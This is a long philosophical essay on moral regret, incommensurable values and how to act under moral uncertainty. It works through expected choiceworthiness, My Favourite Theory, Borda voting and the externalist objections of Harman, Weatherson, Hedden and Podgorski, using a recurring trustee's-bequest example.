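People who choose firmly may still feel bad about what they gave up, as the mayor did about the forest she lost to a highway. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argued that such regret can be reasonable even after a correct choice. In Stocker's view, the better option often does not make up for the loss of the other, because it offers a different kind of good.

Stocker used this as an argument against monism. Thomas Hurka replied on behalf of monists with a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone can give either five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. Giving the ten is better, but the first person then gets nothing, and it seems reasonable to regret that. A monist can likewise regret losing a pleasure for the sake of knowledge, even if both matter only for what they contribute to a single basic value.

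According to the encyclopedia, Hurka's reply only partly succeeds. For a monist who cares only about the total amount of pleasure, who receives it makes no moral difference, so the first person's loss is sad but not a *moral* loss. Williams and Stocker were trying to explain moral regret. Hurka can perhaps answer that people do not sharply distinguish moral regret from sadness. In any case, regret is weak evidence for pluralism, since monists can explain at least some of it.

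Regret is not a sign of doubt either, since the mayor felt it while sure that she had chosen correctly. Doubt can also occur without regret. A man may worry all day that he forgot to feed his neighbour's cat, then find the empty tin and have nothing to regret.

Confusing the two can lead people to hesitate for a bad reason. A trustee who feels awful about the patients might take the feeling as a sign that the decision was wrong and reopen it. But if the trustee had bought the medicine, they might have felt just as bad about the village. Raz makes a similar point about someone forced by poverty to give up one of two incommensurable goods, who would have regretted losing either. Regret may give the trustee a reason to apologise to whoever lost out, or to try to help them in some other way, but it is not by itself a reason to decide more slowly next time.

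### Is a moral choice like choosing a dessert?

Raz's account is easy to accept when someone is choosing between a banana and a pear. No decisive reason favours either, so she takes the one she feels like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this looks much less acceptable in a moral case. If the trustee's reasons do not settle the matter and the trustee chooses libraries out of preference, the patients could fairly complain that their treatment depended on a whim.

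Chang makes a related objection to Raz. If wanting the banana is relevant to the choice of fruit, it should have counted from the beginning, and the banana was then the better choice. If it is not relevant, it cannot make the banana the rational choice once other reasons have run out. She also rejects the idea that a choice is justified as long as nothing counts decisively against it. The law works roughly like that, since people may wear pink socks without a law permitting it. Chang argues that practical reason is different because it applies to everything people do intentionally, so a justified choice must have something positive in its favour.

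Raz can answer part of this. The trustee who keeps the promise has a reason to do so, because they promised, but has no reason why the promise should take priority over the medicine. The choice is arbitrary only in that narrower sense, and morality sometimes requires such choices. A doctor with one dose and two equally sick patients has no reason to treat one *rather than* the other, but she has an excellent reason to treat one of them, so her choice is not frivolous.

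The doctor, however, might draw lots to give each patient a fair chance. A trustee who follows a personal preference gives the patients no such chance. Chang's theory of commitment doesn't obviously help here either. A woman who commits to music mainly shapes her own life, but a trustee who commits to the library decides what happens to other people, and that commitment does little to justify the decision to someone who needed the medicine. The case for choosing freely among eligible options is therefore strongest when the chooser bears most of the burden. When other people bear it, the chooser may also need a fair procedure, though using one does not require any doubt about whether the options are on a par.

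### Standing by convictions unflinchingly

At the end of his 1958 lecture, Berlin approvingly quoted the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that civilised people, unlike barbarians, realise that their convictions are only relatively valid and still stand for them unflinchingly. The political philosopher Michael Sandel thought this brought Berlin close to relativism. *The Contingency of Community*, in the London Review of Books, quotes him asking, "If one's convictions are only relatively valid, why stand for them unflinchingly?" Sandel adds that if values are incommensurable, freedom should be no exception, and he asks what anyone can say in favour of liberalism if freedom is just one value among many.

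Richard Rorty, who wrote the essay, replied that Sandel, like Schumpeter and Berlin, was taking the vocabulary of Enlightenment rationalism for granted. Sandel assumed that a conviction must be more than relatively valid to deserve firm support. But Rorty argued that if a conviction is "only relatively valid" when it can be justified only to people who hold certain other beliefs, then almost every interesting conviction is only relatively valid. The absolutely valid ones would be platitudes and simple sums, which nobody needs to defend unflinchingly.

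A pluralist can also answer without giving up Berlin's belief that values are objective. The validity of a conviction might be relative only in that other reasonable people may rank the same values differently. A nurse who has devoted her life to the dying need not think teaching is a worse career. She can still refuse to abandon her patients when the work gets hard, because the value of caring for them is real even if other work is equally worthwhile.

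This answers Sandel's question about personal convictions better than his question about liberalism. The nurse does not make anyone else become a nurse, whereas a liberal government makes everyone live under laws that protect freedom, including people who would reasonably give more weight to equality or tradition. Showing that freedom is a real value that the government may firmly choose does not show why those people should have to accept the choice. Berlin needs a further argument for that, such as an appeal to the suffering that governments have caused when they could override individual freedom at will.

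## The case for weighing moral theories by their probability

A trustee who knows that neither the library nor the medicine is the better choice can choose either without fear of making a mistake, but few trustees would know that. A more typical trustee might believe that welfare is probably all that matters, yet suspect that breaking a promise is a serious wrong in itself. MacAskill and colleagues advise this person to consider how good or bad each option would be under each moral theory, weight those values by how likely each theory is to be true, and choose the option with the highest average.

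### The formula and the doctor's case

Their rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), gives each option a number. For an option X,

EC(X) = p₁ × CW₁(X) + p₂ × CW₂(X) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(X)

EC(X) is the expected choiceworthiness of option X, and n is the number of moral theories in which the agent has some credence. The agent's credence in theory 1 is p₁, and the credences add up to 1. CW₁(X) is how choiceworthy X is if theory 1 is true. The agent calculates EC for every option and chooses the option with the highest value.

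Jill, the physician in Frank Jackson's case, does the same calculation with facts about drugs instead of moral theories. Her case counts against the rule of doing whatever is most likely to be the best act, because that rule would never let her prescribe the mild drug. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people would blame Jill for prescribing either of the other drugs, even if she was lucky and cured the patient.

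MacAskill and colleagues give a moral version. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will live with a welfare of 50, half that of a healthy person. If Charlotte gets it, she will recover completely, with a welfare of 100. If they share it, each will live with a welfare of 49. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it does not count at all.

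If Charlotte's welfare does not count, the scores are 50 for treating Anne, 49 for sharing and 0 for treating Charlotte. If it counts fully, they are 50, 98 and 100. Sharing averages 73.5 and the other two options each average 50, so Susan should share the drug, even though she is certain that one of the other options is better.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an agent can assign probabilities to basic moral claims even if their truth, unlike a drug's effects, does not involve chance. A critic might object that if promises matter in themselves, they matter necessarily. But the thousandth digit of pi is also fixed by necessity. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, someone who has not looked it up should still treat the chance that it is a 7 as one in ten, and pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

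They also describe a diner, Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make an animal a person. If only factual doubt affected what she ought to do, she might need to find out which kind she had before she could order dinner, and finding out could even be worth a lot of money to her, which seems bizarre.

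Sophie's case is a good reason to treat moral and factual doubt alike, though some philosophers still deny that moral doubt should affect action. But it doesn't favor averaging over other ways of handling doubt. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and say that if a more cautious rule is correct for drugs and bets, people should use it for moral theories too. A trustee who followed such a rule would split the bequest more readily than the calculations below suggest.

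### When the trustee should split

Let *p* be the trustee's credence that only welfare counts, and 1 − *p* the credence that only fidelity counts. Suppose for now that a point in one column of the table is worth as much as a point in the other. Keeping the promise (A) then scores 100(1 − *p*), buying medicine (B) scores 100*p*, and splitting the money (C) scores 60 whatever *p* is.

At equal credence, A and B score 50 each and C scores 60, so the trustee should split. But C has the highest score only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. A trustee with a credence of 0.65 in the welfare view should spend everything on medicine, despite a 35 per cent chance that only the promise mattered.

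How often compromise wins depends on how good the compromise is:

| Score of the split on each view | Credence in the welfare view at which splitting is best |
|---|---|
| 50 | never strictly best |
| 60 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 71 | between 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 95 | between 0.05 and 0.95 |

At 50, the split ties with the other options when the trustee is exactly undecided, and loses otherwise. The last row matches Jackson's case. If death scored 0 and a complete cure 100, the mild drug would score 95, so Jill would need to be almost certain which drug was the cure before gambling on it. Few moral compromises are that good, so someone who generalised from Jill's case to all moral doubt would compromise too often. MEC supports hedging only when the middle option keeps enough of what matters according to each theory.

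A trustee can use the same numbers to judge when it is worth thinking for longer. An undecided trustee who could learn for certain which view was true would choose an option scoring 100 instead of 60, so that knowledge would justify a delay that lost up to 40 points. For a trustee with a credence of 0.9 in the welfare view, it would justify losing only up to 10. But no trustee can get certainty. If a month of reading would at most move *p* from 0.5 to 0.55, the undecided trustee would still split the money, and the patients would have waited a month for a decision that hadn't changed.

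### Two simpler rules

Some philosophers prefer rules that do not require adding up scores from different theories. The simplest is My Favourite Theory, under which people should follow the moral theory they think most likely to be true and ignore the rest. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version in 2014.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one theory. Suppose the trustee has a credence of 0.55 in the welfare view and 0.45 in the fidelity view, and so plans to buy medicine. The trustee then notices that the welfare view has two versions, one that counts animals and one that does not, and gives them credences of 0.30 and 0.25. Fidelity now has the highest credence, so the trustee must keep the promise, even though buying medicine is still the right choice under both versions of the welfare view.

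Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two versions as one theory only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes things worse. They imagine Tracy, who is 98 per cent sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure how much more, so she gives 1 per cent credence to each of 98 slightly different versions. Her other 2 per cent is in utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite theory, so she must do what it recommends even when that is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

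Gustafsson has since abandoned the rule for a different reason. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) argues that following the rule can lead people to make a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the series can be worse according to every theory the person gives any credence.

This could happen, for example, to a trustee whose beliefs shift during the week. On Monday, the trustee is 51 per cent sure of the welfare view and accepts an offer that gains one point of welfare but loses ten of fidelity. By Friday, the trustee is 51 per cent sure of the fidelity view and accepts an offer that gains one point of fidelity but loses ten of welfare. The trustee is now nine points down on both views. If the points count equally, a trustee following MEC would have refused both offers.

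Christian Tarsney suggested a broader version of the rule, in which people group the theories they can compare with one another, average over the theories in each group, and follow the group in which they have the most credence. But according to *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, the same objection applies to this version if the theories in the examples belong to different groups.

The other simple rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the act that is most likely to be right. It handles Tracy's case well, because 98 per cent of her credence counts against the utilitarian option. But it fails in Jackson's case, and it would never permit Susan to share the drug or the trustee to split the money. It also ignores how wrong an act might be. Suppose someone is 51 per cent sure that mice have no moral standing, and could slightly benefit one person by doing terrible harm to thousands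 of mice. My Favourite Option would recommend the act because it is probably right, but doing it would be reckless. My Favourite Theory may recommend it too.

### Are the points worth the same?

These objections make a good case for taking the size of the stakes into account, but this is difficult because the bequest's two columns use separate scales. Multiplying every welfare score by ten would leave the trustee's moral views unchanged. But at equal credence, A would then average 50, B 500 and C 330, so under MEC the trustee should choose the medicine instead of the split.

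More generally, suppose one point of fidelity is worth *k* points of welfare. At equal credence, A scores 50*k*, B scores 50 and C, the split, scores 30 + 30*k*. C is therefore best when *k* is between two-thirds and 1.5, the same limits as for the pluralist's weight *w*. But *w* compares two things that both matter, whereas the unsure monist believes only one of them does, so it is less clear what could make any value of *k* correct.

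Gracely and Brian Hedden both think this problem of intertheoretic comparisons has no solution. If they are right, the formula gives no answer in many of the cases where people most need one. Defenders of MEC have replied in three ways.

#### Common ground

When two theories agree about something, the agreement can provide a common unit. Susan's two hypotheses disagree about Charlotte but agree about Anne, so she can assume that a point of Anne's welfare is worth the same on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. It seems natural for this person to hold the value of welfare fixed while wondering about beauty.

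The trustee's two theories share no value, but a third theory could connect them. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether only pleasure, only achievement, or both have value. He is sure how they would trade off if both were valuable, and uses that exchange rate to compare the two single-value theories. A trustee with some credence in pluralism could do the same. If the trustee thinks a point of fidelity would be worth two points of welfare if both counted, the trustee can reasonably set *k* at 2. A trustee who thought the two values would be incomparable if both counted could not use this method.

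Two theories can also agree on a comparison without sharing a unit of value. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. But suppose the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length in years. Saving a 16-year-old who will live another nine years is then worth √25 − √16, or 1 point, to the prioritarian and 9 points to the utilitarian. Saving a 64-year-old who will live another nine years is worth about 0.54 points to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. If we treat each rescue as equally valuable in both theories, one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

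Common ground works best when the theories differ on a single issue, as Susan's do. It helps much less in comparing utilitarianism with Kant's ethics, unless the agent also believes in something like Abel's third theory.

#### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues think choiceworthiness may be a real quantity, like mass. Two physicists can agree about how all objects compare in mass but disagree about how much mass there is in total. They think two moral theories can similarly rank every option the same way but differ in how much is at stake.

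For example, Ursula used to believe that doing harm is ten times as wrong as allowing it, and now thinks they are equally wrong. She might conclude that allowing harm is as bad as she had thought doing harm was, and be horrified by how many people she has let die. Or she might conclude that doing harm is only as bad as she had thought allowing it was, and blame killers less. The two conclusions imply the same ranking of acts, but they seem to be different beliefs.

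Two versions of a moral theory can differ only in how much importance they assign to things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about whether such versions are rival theories, and about what evidence could favour one over the other. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can compare them using the same methods as in the rest of ethics. For example, a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life matters a million times as much as utilitarians think is less plausible than one on which it matters about as much. People who do not know which version is right can divide their credence among several.

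But even then the trustee has a problem. If a point of fidelity is equally likely to be worth four points of welfare or a quarter of a point, it is worth 2.125 points of welfare on average, and at equal credence in the two theories A wins with about 106 points. Measured in points of fidelity, however, a point of *welfare* is worth 2.125 on average, and B wins by the same margin. To avoid this, the trustee would have to decide where each version of each theory belongs on the universal scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could find that out. Ursula's horror makes it plausible that the stakes can differ between theories, but it does not give the trustee a way to measure the difference.

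#### Equal range and equal variance

A third approach adjusts the scores so that theories with equal credence have equal influence, which MacAskill and colleagues call "equal say". It does not try to discover how much more one theory has at stake than another.

Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range, so that the best available option gets the same top score under each theory and the worst gets the same bottom score. The bequest's table already does this, since each column runs from 0 to 100. Using its points without rescaling therefore gives Lockhart's answer, which is to split the bequest if the theories have equal credence.

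That answer can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the trustee could also spend the money on a quack remedy that would harm the patients. This option scores 0 for fidelity, because it breaks the promise, and −100 for welfare. The welfare scores now have a range of 200, so the trustee must count each point of fidelity as two points of welfare to make the ranges equal. At equal credence, A then scores 100, C scores 90 and B scores 50, so the trustee should now keep the whole promise.

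Lockhart could avoid this by equalising ranges over all conceivable options. But some theories have no best or worst conceivable option. A utilitarian, for example, can always improve the world by adding another happy person. Equalising ranges this way also gives other theories too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act condemns 10 billion people to lives of agony, and 1 per cent sure of a theory on which all lies are absolutely wrong. If the two ranges are equal, a lie is as bad on the second theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the first. It would follow that this person should not lie to a murderer to save their family, even if their credence in the second theory were one in a hundred million.

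They prefer to equalise variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. A theory that treats every lie as the worst possible act puts many options at the extremes, so it has a large variance for its range, and equalising variance shrinks its scores. The method also has a mathematical justification. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a choice. The distance between any other theory's scores and those equal scores corresponds to the square root of its variance, so equalising variance puts every such theory at the same distance from having no influence.

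In the original bequest, equal variance gives the same result as equal range, because the same three scores appear in both columns. When the quack remedy is available, a point of fidelity counts for about 1.8 points of welfare, and the trustee should again keep the promise. Irrelevant options can therefore still change the result under equal variance if the trustee considers only the options at hand. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this drawback, because nobody can survey all conceivable options.

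Variance also depends on how people count options. If the trustee could buy the medicine from either of two suppliers, counting these as two options would change the variance of both columns. MacAskill and colleagues would give each option a size, so that the two purchases together counted as much as the single purchase did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there may be no principled way to choose the sizes.

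MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance only for theories that cannot be compared in any other way. If a utilitarian who cared only about humans began to care about animals too, they would normally think that more was at stake than before. Giving the old and new theories equal variance would imply that each human now mattered less, which would be a strange conclusion to draw from learning that animals matter.

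### Theories that only rank

Many theories only rank options and don't assign them numbers, so MEC can't average them. On Kant's view, for example, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems meaningless to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second.

MacAskill and colleagues borrow a voting method named after Borda. Each theory gives an option one point for every option that it ranks lower, and the agent multiplies the points by their credence in the theory. In one of their examples, a judge believes that the defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She could convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. Her credences are:

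- 0.35 in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal;
- 0.34 in a theory that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction;
- 0.31 in a theory that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction.

Both of the simpler rules would lead her to convict an innocent man. The Borda method scores conviction at 0.70, a retrial at 1.34 and acquittal at 0.96. A retrial wins because every theory ranks it first or second.

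Another family of voting methods picks any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. A retrial wins under these methods too, but sometimes no option beats all the others. In a second example, a manager is choosing between a single mother, a well-qualified graduate and a man from a poor background. By his credences, the mother beats the graduate by 70 to 30, the graduate beats the man by 60 to 40, and the man beats the mother by 70 to 30. If the manager always switched to the option more likely to be better, he could keep switching forever.

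Voting theorists have ways to break such deadlocks, but MacAskill and colleagues reject them because becoming more confident in a theory can change the winner to an option that the theory ranks *lower*. The Borda method avoids this but has its own weakness. It picks the man from the poor background, but would pick the graduate if the mother withdrew.

The Borda method removes the case for compromise in the bequest example. The welfare view ranks medicine first, the split second and the library last, and the fidelity view reverses this order. At equal credence, all three options score 1. If the trustee leans even slightly towards either view, the option that view ranks first wins, so the split is never strictly best. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that some people will find the middle option better in such cases, but they attribute this to a kind of risk aversion, which they also leave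 out of MEC. Splitting the bequest made sense because it scored 60 rather than 50, and a ranking omits those scores.

Theories that leave some options unranked because their values are incomparable raise further problems, which neither averages nor votes can easily solve.

### Theories that permit less than the best

Many people think it is often permissible to do less than the best. Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal or on bed nets, might believe that buying the nets would be admirable but optional. She may also have a small credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. If no theory she takes seriously counts against giving, buying the nets has higher expected choiceworthiness than buying the meal. MEC therefore seems to require her to give, however small her credence in Singer's view.

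MacAskill and colleagues reply that Alice probably also has some credence in the view that her own enjoyment makes the meal the better choice, all things considered. The result then depends on the numbers. They estimate that saving a child's life through charity costs about $3,200. It seems wrong to refuse to spend that much to remove a one-in-ten chance of a child drowning, but less clearly wrong if the chance is one in a hundred. They conclude, very roughly, that people with a credence of at least 0.1 in Singer's view should give, and those with a credence below 0.01 may perhaps keep the money.

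That reply does not help if Alice is certain that giving is both better and optional. Some philosophers think an act is optional when the reasons for it are stronger than those for the alternatives, but not by enough to make it a duty. If Alice accepts this, giving is more choiceworthy, so MEC recommends it even though she is certain that she may go to the restaurant. MacAskill and colleagues do not find this account very plausible. They suggest that anyone who accepts it may need a separate theory of what people are permitted to do when they are morally uncertain, but they do not try to provide one.

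## The case that moral doubt should not change what one does

MacAskill and colleagues advise the trustee to treat moral doubt the way Jill, the physician, treats doubt about her drugs. Some philosophers agree that Jill should take her doubt into account but deny that the trustee should. On their view, what people ought to do depends on which moral principles are true and on their evidence about the facts, not on how confident they are in the principles.

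The trustee ought to keep the promise if only fidelity counts, but ought to buy the medicine if only welfare counts, even if the trustee is 90 per cent sure that only the promise matters. Splitting the bequest would be right if, for example, fidelity and welfare counted equally, but not merely because the trustee cannot decide between them. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) calls this general position normative externalism, because the standards for judging an act are external to the person who acts. That person may have no evidence for the true standards, or even misleading evidence about them.

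### Harman on excuses

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes two people who each have a 10 per cent doubt about keeping a promise. A police officer who is a bad shot has promised to practise today. She is 90 per cent sure that the shooting range is empty, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She should not shoot. A father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to keep the promise, but after hearing some conservative speeches he has a 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong.

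Under MEC, the father should refuse to teach his daughter if the possible wrong of teaching her is grave enough. Harman thinks he should teach her. He knows that by refusing he would be breaking a promise to her only because she is a woman, and she could reasonably resent it. Unlike the officer, who does not know whether her shot might kill someone, the father knows exactly what he would be doing.

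Harman's main argument against letting moral credences decide runs as follows:

1. If what people ought to do depends on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it.
2. People are to blame for an act only if, given their whole state of mind, they ought not to have done it.
3. So if what people ought to do depends on their moral credences, nobody is to blame for doing wrong while certain of a false moral view that requires it.
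4. But some of these people are to blame.
5. So what people ought to do does not depend on their moral credences.

In support of step 4, Harman describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Max seems plainly blameworthy, while a woman who gives her dying husband poison, with every reason to think it is the cure, does not. Harman points out that the woman doesn't know she is poisoning anyone, whereas Max knows he is killing innocent people. Her innocence is therefore no evidence that a false *moral* belief would excuse her.

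Harman denies that Max is to blame only for forming his beliefs carelessly, because that would understate his guilt and because he may not have been careless. He may have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the objections and decided that his critics had fallen for a "wimpy" morality. Ethics is hard, so people can think about it carefully and still reach terrible conclusions.

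Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, accepts that thinking an act right cannot make it right, but replies that the relevant probabilities are not the agent's credences. When someone says "there is a one-in-five chance of rain", she expresses her credence, but her statement is about the weather. She could be very confident of rain and still be wrong that rain was likely. Similarly, the father has a credence of 0.1 in the conservative view, but Sepielli thinks its probability is about zero, so the father has no reason to refuse and Max has no excuse.

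This reply avoids the ugly verdicts but changes the advice. MacAskill and colleagues start from the credences a person actually has. If Sepielli is right, a trustee whose credences are badly mistaken cannot rely on them, and may not know they are mistaken. Harman considers a similar revision that uses only justified credences. She objects that Max would still be to blame even if he had learned his code from people he had good reason to trust.

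MacAskill and colleagues appeal instead to conscientiousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they see some merit in a person doing what she believes is right, whether or not her belief is true. Harman can allow that there is an answer to what the father would do if his moral credences guided him, but not an interesting one. She compares the question with asking what a woman should believe about the age of the earth if she ignored the scientists and considered only the word of a man who says it is 6,000 years old.

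Sepielli thinks the question about moral credences is worth asking, because a person who wants to do right but does not know what is right can still try her best, and she needs to know what that would be. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of rightness. One depends on the true moral theory and the probabilities of the facts, as Harman says, and the other also depends on the probabilities of moral theories. He sees no need to combine them into a single verdict, because they never seem to conflict from the agent's point of view. If she is certain of a theory, she follows it, and if she is not, she can only use the second kind.

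Harman's argument is most convincing when the false view is monstrous. But both of the trustee's views are respectable, and few people would strongly blame a trustee who split the money because of honest doubt. Anyone who thinks the trustee should have ignored that doubt needs a reason other than Harman's.

### Weatherson on caring about the wrong thing

Weatherson compares two cooks. Carla is making a cake for a fundraiser and has an unmarked bottle that she is pretty sure contains sweetener, but it might be arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and concluded that eating meat is permissible, but she is not certain. Weatherson stipulates that both are right. He thinks Carla should still leave out the sweetener, but Martha may eat the steak.

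Weatherson shows that one objection to ignoring moral doubt relies on a self-defeating principle, that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha accepts this principle and knows that she is almost but not quite sure that eating steak is permissible. She can then deduce that eating steak is definitely wrong for her, so she should not have been almost sure that it was permissible. The principle would make ordinary doubt about meat incoherent for anyone who believed it. More careful principles avoid this problem, such as one on which the risky choice is irrational instead of wrong.

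His main objection is to Martha's motive if she chose tofu just to be safe. As Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, reconstructs it, the argument is roughly this:

1. Someone who avoids an act only because it might be wrong is concerned with rightness as such.
2. Good people care instead about the things that make acts right or wrong, such as a friend's need or an animal's pain.
3. Being concerned with rightness as such is a moral fault, which Weatherson, following the philosopher Michael Smith, calls fetishism.
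4. So people do nothing wrong when they ignore the risk that an act is wrong.

The idea draws partly on Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If he has to check that morality permits him to favour his wife, he has had "one thought too many", and she would presumably hope that the thought of her was enough to make him save her.

Tarsney doubts that concern for rightness is always cold. A man who returns an overpayment from the tax office "because it was the right thing to do" seems admirable. A person can also act from this concern without constantly thinking about it, just as a pilot may check the de-icing fluid because she cares about her passengers' safety, without thinking about them at each step.

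Sepielli (2016) denies both that hedging requires this motive and that the motive is bad. As Tarsney explains, Sepielli thinks a diner could order the curry out of concern for the cow's suffering, even if she is unsure whether that suffering matters morally. The trustee could likewise split the bequest out of concern for both the villagers and the patients. Sepielli adds that a rule could be correct even if only people with bad motives followed it. For example, a shopkeeper who gives the right change purely out of fear of the police still acts correctly.

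Weatherson's view also has an awkward consequence when people change their minds. If a utilitarian comes to believe that promises matter in themselves, one would expect a good person in her position to start caring more about promises. But on Weatherson's view, she should care about whatever really matters, so if utilitarianism is true, what she cares about should not change.

Weatherson's second argument compares moral doubt with doubt about one's own good. A man is fairly sure, but not certain, that appreciating beauty is not what makes a life go well. He passes a gallery whose paintings he would not enjoy, and goes home. He does not seem irrational, though he has ignored a chance that the visit would have improved his life. But very little is at stake in one visit. If he thought it nearly as likely as not that beauty was most of what made life worth living, and he never looked at a painting,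 his indifference would be harder to defend.

### Hedden on comparing the stakes

Harman and Weatherson object to hedging even if people could calculate how to do it. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that they can't. MITE is his name for MEC, and stands for "maximize intertheoretic expectation". His argument has four steps:

1. An acceptable rule for moral doubt must consider how much is at stake on each theory, and not just how likely each theory is.
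2. To do this, the rule must put the stakes on a common scale.
3. The theories themselves do not supply a common scale, and any scale we impose on them is arbitrary.
4. So no acceptable rule exists.

For example, suppose an agent is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness. A policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but reduce average happiness from *x* to *x*/2. Total happiness would therefore rise from 6 billion *x* to 12 billion *x*. If she measures the gain in total happiness and the loss in average happiness on one scale, MEC recommends the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999 per cent sure that the average is what matters. She could first multiply the average by some large number, but neither theory specifies which number.

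Defenders of MEC have proposed several ways to find a common scale. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, adds that people sometimes start with a comparison in mind. For example, a student who begins to suspect that factory farming is as bad as cruelty to humans already takes for granted how bad that cruelty is. Hedden himself allows that someone with many firm judgements about what to do in cases of moral doubt could use them to set a scale and then apply it to other cases.

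His example is a serious problem for anyone who wants a formula for every kind of moral doubt. But even if some theories cannot be compared, it doesn't follow that moral doubt is always irrelevant. Susan, with her vial and her two patients, can still compare two views that differ only about the chimpanzee. And if an option is better on every view a person takes seriously, she can choose it without comparing the stakes.

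Hedden also questions whether anyone needs a rule for moral doubt, arguing that moral truths are accessible in principle, whereas facts such as a drug's effects may not be. But people may have to decide before they can discover the moral truth. Tarsney argues that someone who has to choose while morally unsure, as Susan does, could follow the advice to take the truly best option only by a lucky guess.

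### Podgorski's objection

Externalists agree that moral opinions can be evidence about non-moral facts. In one of Harman's cases, a woman does not know what a button does. An adviser who shares her sound moral views warns her of a 10 per cent chance that pressing it is gravely wrong. She should infer that it might kill someone, and not press it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Abelard Podgorski argues that when factual and moral beliefs are linked in this way, a view that ignores people's moral credences will sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than another available act.

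A variation on the bequest can show how. Suppose a donor who knows the moral truth offers the trustee one of two sealed envelopes. The trustee thinks it equally likely that only welfare counts and that only fidelity counts, and knows how the donor filled the envelopes:

| | If only welfare counts | If only fidelity counts |
|---|---|---|
| First envelope | nothing | medicine worth 100 points of welfare |
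| Second envelope | medicine worth 10 points of welfare | library funds worth 10 points of fidelity |

The first envelope contains medicine only if medicine does not matter. The trustee can therefore be certain that the second is better.

Now suppose that only welfare counts. An externalist ignores the trustee's moral credences but keeps the factual ones. The first envelope has a 50 per cent chance of containing 100 points of welfare, for an average of 50. The second has a 50 per cent chance of containing 10, for an average of 5. So the trustee ought to take the first envelope, despite knowing that it contains nothing of value whichever view is true.

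An externalist could avoid this result by assuming the true moral theory when calculating the factual odds. If only welfare counts, the first envelope is certainly empty, so the trustee should take the second. But the trustee is not certain that it is empty, so the externalist would have to give up the appealing idea that people should act on their own evidence about the facts. The objection could also apply without a donor who knows the moral truth, for example to someone who treats a wise friend's behaviour as evidence of what is right.

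### Doubt about how to handle doubt

A trustee who is unsure which moral theory is true may also be unsure whether to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC) or follow My Favourite Theory. Choosing between them requires a further rule, and the trustee may be unsure of that rule as well. If a rule applies to people only to the extent that they believe it, they could need infinitely many rules before they could act.

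Tarsney interprets Weatherson as using this regress to argue for externalism. Nobody has to consult infinitely many rules, so at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they are sure of it. Weatherson thinks the true moral principles apply in this way. Tarsney agrees that some rule must, but thinks it is a principle of rationality that requires people to act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. If he is right, the regress stops at a rule that makes moral beliefs relevant.

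Sepielli points out that the regress arises from factual doubt as well as moral doubt. Jill could be unsure whether to choose the drug with the best average outcome or to avoid the worst outcome at any cost, and she could also be unsure how to resolve that doubt. Sepielli concludes that everyone who wants rules to guide action has to deal with the regress, including people who don't hedge against moral doubt.

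He also thinks people can often reach a decision without settling on a rule. Suppose the trustee has a credence of 0.55 in the welfare view. My Favourite Theory recommends buying medicine (B), while MEC recommends the split (C), which scores 60 to B's 55. The trustee is 80 per cent confident in MEC, so following the more probable rule leads to C. Weighing the rules by their stakes may also lead to C. If each rule gives 10 to the option it recommends and −10 to the other, as in Sepielli's own example, C averages 6 and B averages −6. The trustee can then split the money without knowing which way of choosing between the rules is correct.

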